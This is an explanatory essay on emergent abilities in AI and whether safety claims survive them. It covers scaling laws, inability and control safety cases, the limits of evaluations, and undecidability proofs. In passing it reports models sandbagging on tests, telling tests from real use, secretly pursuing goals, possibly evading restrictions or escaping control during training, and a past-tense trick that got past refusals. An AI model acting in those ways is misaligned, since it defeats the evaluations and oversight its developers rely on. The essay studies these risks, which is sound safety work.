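# Emergent behaviour in AI systems: can it be studied, and can safety claims survive it?

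## What "emergence" means in AI

In artificial intelligence, emergence means that a trained model has abilities or habits that nobody programmed into it. Models trained only to predict the next word of a text have turned out to be able to translate, do arithmetic and tell stories. Many models also flatter their users, even when this makes their answers less accurate, though no developer wrote an instruction to flatter. The word is much older than AI, and researchers now use it in at least three senses. A behaviour can be emergent in one sense but not another, and telling the senses apart takes some knowledge of how language models are trained.

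### How a language model learns

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. These start at random values. During training, the network takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-backed review of the evidence.

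Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as testing whether a program runs correctly.

Programmers specify how a network should learn from data, then test the finished model to find out what it learned. They do not type in facts or rules of grammar. Thomas Woodside, in a 2024 explainer for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the examples "apples grow on trees" and the rule that the verb "bring" needs an object. Trained models pick up both.

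Chance also affects training through the initial values of the parameters and the order of the training data, which are both fixed by a number called the random seed. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compares ten versions of a 410-million-parameter model that differ only in their seed. They come from *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection that covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The exceptions matter for any claim about emergence, because a comparison with only one run per size cannot separate the effect of size from chance.

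### Loss, scaling laws and benchmarks

Training reduces a number called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. The average loss over a long text measures how badly the model predicts.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss falls according to a power law as model size, dataset size and training compute (the amount of calculation spent on training) grow. A power law has the form y = ax^b, so multiplying x by ten changes y by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point. A fitted formula of this kind that relates loss to model size, data or compute is called a scaling law.

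For compute, the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found was about −0.050. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.00:

| Training compute | Loss | Average probability given to the correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10× | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100× | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000× | 2.12 | 12.0% |

The last column converts the loss back into a probability, so it is a geometric average. The gains are dependable, but at this rate, halving the loss would take 2^20 (about a million) times as much compute.

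Such a curve cannot continue indefinitely, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would sometimes get the next word wrong. Later fits therefore add a constant, the "irreducible" loss E, so that L = E + A·C^−α, where C is compute and A and α are fitted to the data. Only the part of the loss above E shrinks as compute grows. The 2020 exponents have also been revised. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares them with an influential 2022 fit and points to a difference in how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, and the later team included them. The general shape of the curve held up, but it remains a summary of observations. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that a scaling law can describe behaviour without fully explaining its causes.

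Loss measures how well a model predicts text in general. To measure particular abilities, researchers use benchmarks, which are standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks, such as trivia questions or sums. Benchmark scores tend to improve as loss falls, but the link is loose, and an individual score can stay flat or jump while loss falls steadily. Kaplan and colleagues warned in their own paper that steady falls in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability, much as the steady growth of an economy does not reveal the particular inventions behind it.

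### Three senses of the word

In its broadest sense, "emergent" describes anything a model acquires that nobody designed into it. CSET calls this kind of emergence "the rule, not the exception" in deep learning, since people design only the simple structure of the network and its training algorithm. Spelling and finding security flaws in software are both emergent abilities in this sense. Post-training makes the definition a little harder to apply, because a developer who rewards working code has asked for the ability to write code but hasn't specified how the network should do it.

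A narrower use took hold in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, applied the word to abilities that are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Three-digit addition became the standard example: smaller models almost always failed at it, but scores rose sharply past a certain model size. This use emphasizes surprise. Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, lists "not easily predicted" and "not explicitly specified by the trainer" as separate features of these abilities.

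Even this narrower use combines two ideas, suddenness and unpredictability, and either can occur without the other. Water boils suddenly, but at a predictable temperature. An ability can also grow steadily and still surprise people because nobody thought to test for it. Bengio and colleagues define emergence by unpredictability alone. In their glossary, a capability is emergent if it appears unexpectedly during training and would be hard to predict even for someone who knew every detail of the set-up.

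The oldest use of the term comes from the study of complex systems. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces it to the philosopher George Henry Lewes in 1877. The paper follows the idea through the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in 1972 that entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity, to John Hopfield, who in 1982 described computation in neural networks as a collective property of many simple units. In this tradition, emergence means that a system gains a new and simpler level of description. An engineer, for example, can predict the flow of water through a pipe from bulk quantities such as pressure and ignore the individual molecules. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses this step from molecules to fluid dynamics as its example, and the step requires no abrupt change.

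For a language model, the equivalent would be a compact account of its inner workings, such as a procedure for carrying digits that predicts its answers to sums without reference to billions of weights. A graph of test scores cannot establish that such an account exists, so Berti and colleagues conclude that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence as Anderson understood it. The complex-systems use of the term also does not imply that the behaviour of the whole is beyond explanation. Some philosophers have defined a "strong" emergence that makes it impossible to derive the whole from the parts, but CSET rules that out for deep learning, where the derivation is only very difficult. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that their scaling laws might resemble the ideal gas law, which relates the large-scale properties of a gas while ignoring most of the detail of its molecules.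 If they were right, these smooth scaling laws are among the simplest higher-level descriptions in the field.

### One ability, undesigned and gradual

An ability can be emergent in one sense of the word but not in another, as GPT-3's recall of facts shows. OpenAI, which presented the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), trained it on a single objective that was not tailored to any task, then tested it on three sets of factual questions with no means of looking anything up. On one set, TriviaQA, the largest version answered 64.3% correctly with no worked examples in the prompt and 71.2% with several. Nobody had designed a store of facts into the model, so the ability was emergent in the broad sense. But performance on all three sets rose "very smoothly" as model size increased, with no threshold below which the ability was missing.

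Newer measurements are consistent with this. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) covers 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and finds that the quality of factual recall rises linearly with the logarithm of model size. Size accounts for about 79% of the variation. Llama models recall facts better than the common trend predicts, and Gemma and Qwen models do worse, so training methods or data also matter.

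A tighter comparison holds the training data fixed. The five models in *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family built mainly for Romanian, were all trained on the same text, and their accuracy on a quiz benchmark rose by about 19.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. That trend implies a gain of roughly 12 points for a fourfold increase. The actual gain between the models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters was 13.4 points, from 51.6% to 65.0%. Five models are a small sample, and the trend cannot continue indefinitely because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Within the measured range, however, someone with the smaller models' scores could have roughly predicted the largest model's score.

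None of these curves shows whether factual recall is also emergent in the complex-systems sense, because that depends on what happens inside the network.

Because the broad and narrow meanings of emergence easily diverge, it helps to give them different names. The term "emergent behaviour" is best reserved for any ability or disposition that arises from training without anyone designing it in. A "jump" is a sudden rise in a measured ability from one model size or generation to the next. A "transition" occurs within a single training run, when a model goes from failing at something to succeeding at it in a short stretch of training.

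### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Both capabilities and propensities can emerge in AI systems. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, or dispositions, which are what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. It produces the best allocation when those factors are absent, but keeps producing unfair ones when they are present. More skill at scheduling would not remove the bias.

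The two also behave differently as quantities. In the standard model of a test, which psychologists developed for human exams, the chance of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how sharply the odds change, and σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a disposition, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1:

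P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

The result is a hill-shaped curve, high only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, which are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A system with too much aversion to risk takes the certain $10, and one with far too little takes the 1% chance of $500. Both do worse on average than a system in between, which takes the 50% chance of $30.

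The researchers pushed models towards one extreme or the other on four traits, including risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. Estimates from one benchmark then predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and combining capabilities and propensities gave better predictions than using either alone. This is good evidence that a disposition can be measured, but the traits were mild and the researchers had induced them, which is an easier case than a harmful tendency that arose unnoticed.

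The distinction between capability and propensity determines what kind of evidence is relevant to safety. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model might be harmless because it cannot do something dangerous, or because it can but does not. CSET notes that tests can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent, since a better prompt may bring out what the testers missed. Propensities pose a different difficulty, because a propensity that is invisible in one situation may be strong in another.

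### Two objections

Two separate objections follow from this. The first is that emergent behaviour cannot be studied. On this view, if nobody designed an ability and no smaller model displays it, researchers have no design to consult and no earlier example to examine, so they can only record the ability after it appears. The second is that nobody can support a claim that a system with emergent behaviour is safe, because the claim has to cover what the system will do and tests cover only what it has done so far.

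How widely the two objections apply depends on what "emergent" means. If it means undesigned, both apply to every neural network in use, including those whose abilities grow steadily, as factual recall does. If it means sudden and unforeseeable, they apply to fewer cases, and how many abilities arise that way is an empirical question.

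## The argument that emergence makes safety claims unsound

The objection about safety is easiest to assess as a series of steps:

1. Many claims that an AI system is safe are inability arguments: the system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing.
2. Tests can show that a system has an ability, but they cannot show that it lacks one.
3. New abilities can appear between one test and the next.
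4. A clean test result therefore gives little support to the claim that a system, or its successor, is safe.

Steps 1 to 3 are premises and step 4 is the conclusion. Only step 3 depends on abilities being new. Step 2 would be a problem even for a model that never changed, because its developers might not have discovered everything it could already do.

### Safety by inability

In several industries, companies justify a product's safety with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments AI developers can make into four groups. Developers can argue that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without restrictions (inability), that restrictions such as monitoring would stop it from causing one (control), or that it could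 do great harm but reliably would not (trustworthiness). They can also rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers (deference). Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with inability and move through the list as their systems became more powerful.

To make an inability argument, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) first lists the ways people or the AI system itself could cause the harm. It then designs "proxy tasks", safe stand-ins for the dangerous ones, such as a quiz on the relevant biology in place of building a weapon. The developers check that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on demonstrations of how to do them. They must also argue that the model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as inventive as real attackers. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) separates direct inability arguments, which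 test the dangerous action itself, from indirect ones, which test a skill that the action requires.

Google DeepMind published an indirect safety argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The company reasoned that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

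Most inability arguments have been less formal. In *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, a 2025 news article in Transformer, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, said that AI companies implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify safety. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) rejects the view that a developer can stop testing once it has shown that its model lacks dangerous abilities, partly because the developer also needs to know whether its safeguards will hold up as later models improve.

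### Three kinds of surprise

Three surprises can undermine an inability argument. The next model may have an ability that the current one lacks. The current model may have an ability that its testers looked for but failed to bring out, or one that nobody thought to look for.

People often call all three emergence, but each needs a different remedy. Better forecasting would help with the next model but wouldn't uncover an ability that testers have already missed. More skilful testing would find missed abilities, but only those the testers were looking for. Even expert accounts conflate the three. Bengio and colleagues illustrate "emergent capabilities" with models that became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That improvement came from a new way of prompting, so it is an example of a missed ability and gives no evidence about what a larger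 model would do.

### Abilities that testers miss

The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* illustrates step 2 with the example of lying. If a model tells no lies in a hundred tests, that proves only that it did not lie in those hundred situations.

This is right about proof, but a safety case deals in probabilities, and a clean test can still be evidence. Its weight depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and d the chance that the test would detect it. If the test never gives a false alarm, the probability after a clean result is

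p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

Suppose p is 30%. If a test that would catch the ability 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to about 4%, but if the test would catch it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 26%. Step 2 is therefore too strong. The dispute is over how large d is and whether anyone can know it.

Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the fullest case for this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). They accept that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, and safeguards must allow for it. Results also carry over to similar questions, so a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably score about the same on others like them. But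 that score may not predict how well the model would do on real attackers' tasks, which don't come from a standard set.

They next argue that tests cannot set an upper bound on what a model can do. A score depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools or further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance, and there is no principled way to tell whether they have succeeded. Their main example is from 2024. On a security benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. Researchers at Google then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure for using them, and it exploited 71% of the flaws when given one attempt and all of them when given several.

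Anyone who had taken 5% as the model's limit would have been wrong by a factor of 14. This example shows that such errors can be very large without any change to the model, but it covers only one model and one type of flaw, so it does not show how large they usually are. The researchers still found the missing ability by trying harder, which suggests that effort raises d, though nobody can say by how much.

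Two further problems make d harder to estimate. A model can learn from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks during use. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments, and that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Extra training on worked examples can counter sandbagging where people can supply the examples, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that people can't do so for abilities beyond those of any human.

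An outside team has since put DeepMind's safety case through this kind of scrutiny, spending about four person-months on it (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The results gave moderate support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show expert-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. The findings on situational awareness followed the same pattern. The reviewers chose not to publish numerical estimates because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. Their judgement fits a moderate reading of step 2, on which a clean test result is some evidence of safety,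 but much weaker evidence about real use than about the test setting.

The review also found a weakness unrelated to hidden abilities. DeepMind had assumed that severe harm requires great stealth, but the reviewers pointed out that a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without any stealth. Even a perfect test of an ability is of little use if the harm does not require that ability.

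### Abilities that arrive with the next model

Step 3 owes much to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic. The paper observes that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable abilities. The predictable loss makes a large investment less risky, but a developer cannot calculate which abilities it is paying for. The paper argues that the predictable loss therefore speeds up the building of models whose effects are hard to anticipate.

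A model's average loss can be predictable even when its performance on a particular task is not, because any one task makes up a tiny part of what the model predicts. Suppose one kind of sum accounts for one token in 100,000, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0. The average loss then falls by 0.00003, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than individual days.

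They give three examples of what they call abrupt scaling:

| Task | Smaller models | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition (GPT-3) | under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters; 8% at 13 billion | 80% at 175 billion |
| Multiple-choice knowledge test, where guessing scores 25% (DeepMind's Gopher) | under 30% below 6 billion parameters | 60% at 280 billion |
| Writing short programs (Google models) | 6% at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |

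The examples differ more than their shared label suggests. The program-writing score doubled when the model doubled in size, a modest gain in absolute terms. The Gopher comparison is between models that differ more than fortyfold in size, so it doesn't show how steeply performance rose between those sizes. Addition is the most striking case, but even there the 13-billion-parameter model's 8% score would have warned a developer that something had begun to change, although it would not have let them predict 80%.

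Developers who test for dangerous abilities hope for warnings of this kind. They look for precursors, which are measurable changes that tend to come before an ability, and if they find none, they treat further scaling as safe for a while. Barnett and Thiergart object that this assumes a wide enough gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability, and they set out three scenarios.

In the scenario developers intend, the precursor appears well before the dangerous ability, and a routine test detects the precursor in time for developers to put safeguards in place.

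The gap may also be smaller than expected. If the dangerous ability needs only twice as much computing power as the precursor, a developer who tests after each fourfold increase may discover both at once. More frequent tests would help, but better algorithms or tools can also improve a model enough to close the gap without any increase in computing power.

In the remaining scenario, the dangerous ability appears without warning. Abilities need not arrive in a fixed order, and a single underlying change might produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together. More frequent testing would not help, because the precursor would never exist alone. A breakthrough in training methods could also remove the warning by skipping the expected sequence.

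Barnett and Thiergart present these scenarios as possibilities and do not estimate how often each occurs. The possibilities are enough to rule out a guarantee that warnings will come, but how much trust a precursor deserves depends on how regularly abilities have followed their precursors in practice. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers disagree about how unpredictable sudden gains are and cannot yet tell whether new methods of prediction will make them easier to foresee.

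An inability argument can also expire through planned progress, without any sudden jump in ability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that situational awareness, and some of the skills that make up stealth, are useful in a commercial product, so DeepMind will be working to strengthen abilities that its argument requires the models to lack. They asked for a statement of how long the argument stays valid and what evidence would overturn it. In a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and four others worked through a safety case for a fictional robotics company that uses an AI agent to write product code. One challenge they had to address was growth in the agent's abilities during the period the claim covered.

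### Abilities nobody thought to test for

Ganguli and colleagues ran an experiment to show how an ability can go unnoticed. They asked language models of different sizes to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they thought such models should never perform. They gave the models a short description of each defendant. The data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk-scoring program called COMPAS had already assessed.

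Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Nobody had trained the models for this task, and the ability would have stayed unknown if the researchers had not thought to test for it.

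This surprise did not need a jump. Smooth progress is no protection against a gap in the list of tests.

The Centre for Future Generations compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who do not know how many eggs there are. It points out that users found some of ChatGPT's oddities only after its release. Asked to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", for example, the chatbot defined the word "distribute" instead. That was harmless, but Barnett and Thiergart worry that a language model that has also learned from genetic data might identify biological dangers that no human expert would think of, so no expert would write a test for them.

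The point also applies to organised searches for problems. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, especially if the team had limited access or resources. Safeguards have similar gaps. For example, researchers got past some models' refusals by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

### Three conclusions of different strength

Critics draw at least three conclusions from this argument, and the evidence supports them unequally.

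The boldest conclusion is that no safety claim about a system with emergent behaviour is sound. This does not follow from the premises, because step 1 is only that many safety claims are inability arguments. In a control argument, one can assume that the model is both capable and hostile, and then examine whether the safeguards would hold. The objection still partly applies to control arguments, since Clymer and colleagues base them on the same kinds of test. A red team has to show that the model cannot evade its restrictions, and a new ability to evade them would invalidate the result. Trustworthiness arguments face a separate difficulty, because behaviour can change in unfamiliar conditions. To show that no safety claim is sound, a critic would need a separate case against each type of argument.

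Yampolskiy (2024) comes close to this position in *On monitorability of AI*. He argues that it is infeasible to monitor advanced AI systems accurately enough to predict certain abilities before they appear. If he is right, any safety claim that depends on such a prediction fails. But a claim that a model is running on an isolated computer, or that its developer can switch it off, may not depend on predicting such abilities.

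A narrower conclusion is that inability arguments about future models are unsound. Barnett and Thiergart defend a version of this, and describe the limits of testing as fundamental as long as researchers measure abilities only by observing behaviour. Their argument is persuasive against anyone who infers that next year's model will be safe because today's model passed its tests, since all three kinds of surprise threaten that inference. It is weaker against a developer who claims only that a dangerous ability is improbable in a slightly larger model. Whether that claim is reasonable depends on how well forecasts have worked, which can't be determined by listing ways they could fail.

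The mildest conclusion, which even supporters of testing accept, is that inability arguments need wider margins. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers demonstrate a "margin of safety" by giving the model easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that fails even these is probably far from being able to do the hard version, so better prompts or tools are less likely to make it succeed. Their example of a system with such a margin is GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. GPT-4 Turbo had no margin on the security benchmark even before the improved tools, because it could already do the task 5% of the time. Barnett and Thiergart likewise want the thresholds for halting development to be far more cautious than reliable tests would require.

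Wide margins force developers to give up inability arguments earlier. Clymer and colleagues expected these arguments to stop working eventually anyway, since a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control at Redwood Research, told Transformer in 2025 that inability arguments would fail "over the next year". Neither prediction depends on hidden or sudden abilities, because models would start to pass the tests. The objection from emergence matters most before then, while a model still fails the tests and its developer has to decide how far to trust that result.

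### Testing before release

The most direct reply to the argument is that a developer can detect an ability without having predicted it. The developer can finish training a model and test it thoroughly before deciding whether to release it. If a dangerous ability has appeared without warning, the developer can discover it in the laboratory, before any criminal or terrorist has access to the model.

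Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply for misuse, but only if the testers are better than the attackers at finding what the model can do. Testers can gain an advantage by working with versions that have had no safety training, or by training the model further on dangerous tasks. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them, because attackers can then do the same. Testers can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a well-funded state. Barnett and Thiergart doubted that the tests of 2024 met this standard.

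Events in 2025 gave the reply some support. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This weakens step 2 considerably, because the difficulty of proving that a model lacks an ability does less harm when developers treat an unclear result as a reason for caution. For this risk, those companies were also no longer relying on the models' inability but on their safeguards.

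The reply is that a model can do harm before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists three ways: someone could steal the model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals its developers never intended while working inside the company. A test just before public release comes too late for all three. Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they sell. Internal deployment can also be broad. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case for internal deployment could not tell whether it covered a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

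METR considers testing before release probably necessary and able to prevent many harms from outside users. It also wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before their own staff use a model widely. Earlier testing would address much of the risk from internal use, but not the risk during training. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a sufficiently powerful and misaligned model could escape its developer's control during training. Testing the finished model cannot guard against that, so the developer would have to judge from weaker models whether the training run was safe to begin.

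## The objection that emergence cannot be studied

Testing a model is useful only if people can learn something general from the results, and some critics doubt that they can when the behaviour is emergent. The conceptual version of their objection is that "emergence" is only a name for ignorance. The formal version is that, according to mathematical proofs, no one can determine how complex programs will behave.

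### A word that explains nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the conceptual objection in a 2007 essay, *The Futility of Emergence*. People usually define emergence as high-level behaviour that arises from the interaction of many low-level parts. Yudkowsky replies that this definition fits everything larger than a quark. He argues that someone who learns that intelligence is "emergent" can make no new predictions about how minds behave, but may feel that the question has been answered and stop asking.

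He accepts saying that one thing emerges from another, but objects to offering "emergence" as the explanation. Chemistry can be said to emerge from interactions between atoms because physicists have a specific, checkable model of those interactions. By the same standard, "addition emerged at scale" does not explain why a language model can add. "The model learned a procedure for carrying digits" might explain it, and could turn out to be false.

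*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word "emergence" does carry information, because it means that the whole has a property its parts lack. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that runs from physics to sociology, also treats this novelty as the defining feature. Diamond and graphite are both made of carbon atoms, but diamond is hard and transparent while graphite is soft and black. This definition excludes properties such as a diamond's weight, which is the sum of the weights of its atoms. Calling a property emergent still only describes it, so Yudkowsky is right that an explanation has to come from somewhere else.

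McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for novelty. People who claim that emergence cannot be studied often assume that unpredictability is part of the concept.

### What a claim of emergence would have to show

Krakauer and colleagues ask for the kind of model that Yudkowsky found missing. Their minimum requirement is the one familiar from complex systems, a simpler description that still predicts what the system does. For a language model, it would have to leave out both the weights and the activations, which are the values the network computes as it processes text. They also list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

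| Condition | What it means | Evidence from neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description | In one image network, the statistical pattern of the weights changed form at a turning point in the loss |
| Criticality | The system changes rapidly, as water does when it freezes, and needs a new description afterwards | Test scores sometimes jump, but it is unclear whether abilities have distinct phases |
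| Compression | The model builds a compact internal representation and uses it | A network that learned the board game Othello may have done this |
| Novel bases | The model finds a small set of building blocks for encoding regularities | Researchers know little about this in language models |
| Generalisation | What the model learned on one task works on different tasks | There is some evidence, but several celebrated abilities later proved fragile |

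Language models raise a further difficulty, because training may have built an apparently new ability into the network piece by piece. Water molecules are simple and nearly identical, so the patterns in a flowing river come from their interactions. Training, by contrast, adjusts each parameter of a network individually to fit an enormous amount of human text. Krakauer and colleagues compare this to a computer program that does not work until the programmer adds the last control loop, at which point its performance jumps even though nothing has emerged. They therefore want researchers to look inside the network.

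Krakauer and colleagues judge the evidence for emergent abilities in language models to be provocative but "incomplete". Nobody has conclusively shown that the abilities in question are new, general, absent from simpler models and unpredictable from the training data. The Othello network comes closer to meeting their standard. It learned only from sequences of legal moves, yet researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Other researchers later described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues think there is only weak evidence that the network uses it to choose moves.

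Havlík (2025) takes the opposite view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that LLMs' abilities are emergent in the same way as phenomena in physics or biology. He argues that each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, while an ability such as recognising cats belongs to the whole network. He also stresses how sensitive networks are to their initial weights, since changing a single one by about 10^−10 can have as much effect as choosing them all again at random.

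This sensitivity makes it hard to predict the exact network that training will produce, but the network's abilities may still be predictable. Training in the PolyPythias collection was largely stable across random seeds, even though each new seed replaces all the initial weights.

The dispute over the word "emergence" matters little for safety. A model that can break into computers is dangerous whether it uses a compact internal procedure or thousands of memorised tricks. But the difference affects what testers can infer, because a general procedure is more likely to work on targets outside the tests.

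### Proofs that no general test exists

The formal objection starts from computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do. A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if one algorithm always finishes and gives the right answer for every program. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that the halting problem, whether a given program ever stops on a given input, is undecidable.

Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. As Fox (2024) states it in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, a property of partial computable functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial. A partial computable function is the input-output behaviour of a program that may never stop on some inputs. A property is trivial if every such function has it or none does. "Never gives a harmful answer" is not trivial, so no algorithm can decide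 it correctly for every program.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this. Suppose an algorithm, Harm, could tell for any program whether it will harm people. For any program T and input I, we can build a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops on I. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

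Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give a more intuitive construction. They imagine a model that contains a copy of the verifier and runs it on the model's own code. The model misbehaves if the verifier's answer is "aligned" and behaves well if the answer is "misaligned", so the verifier is wrong either way.

The most ambitious result is in Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which argues that no verifier for highly general AI can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound verifier never approves an unsafe system, a complete one approves every safe system, and a tractable one finishes in a practical amount of time.

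Considering only finite computers does not restore a universal guarantee. Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita applies this to the range of hardware on which an AI system might run.

He then considers systems that rewrite themselves, with a fixed rule converting each version into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe system unsafe, and some technical conditions hold, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the rule changes its safety status. A lasting safety certificate is therefore possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

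### From every program to one program

These theorems show that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program. To show that emergent behaviour cannot be studied, a critic would need to establish that nobody can learn the answer for the particular system they are studying. That much stronger claim does not follow from the theorems. Fox points out that Rice's theorem leaves open whether someone can settle any particular case.

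Alfonseca and colleagues show how hard the problem is with a puzzle that also illustrates this gap. It concerns Turing machines, a very simple kind of computer, that have n internal states, start with a blank tape and eventually stop. The "busy beaver" is the one that leaves the most symbols on the tape. No algorithm can identify busy beavers in general, but by 2016 mathematicians had found them for every n up to four, and only about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved. An online collaboration resolved the last of these in 2024, proving that no five-state machine beats the record-holder from 1989, which writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps.

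The collaboration succeeded by finding arguments that suited particular machines. Such work quickly becomes difficult. For example, a six-state machine found in 2010 writes more than 10^18,267 symbols.

Unlike an arbitrary program, a current neural network of fixed size does a fixed amount of calculation and then stops, so the halting problem does not arise for a single pass through it. Melo and colleagues note that if the network's input is L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe.

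Testing every possible prompt is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 tokens. An agent that runs a model in an open-ended loop is also no longer guaranteed to stop, unless its developer limits the number of steps. For real systems, then, the main obstacle is the size of the search, but evidence from samples can still reduce uncertainty.

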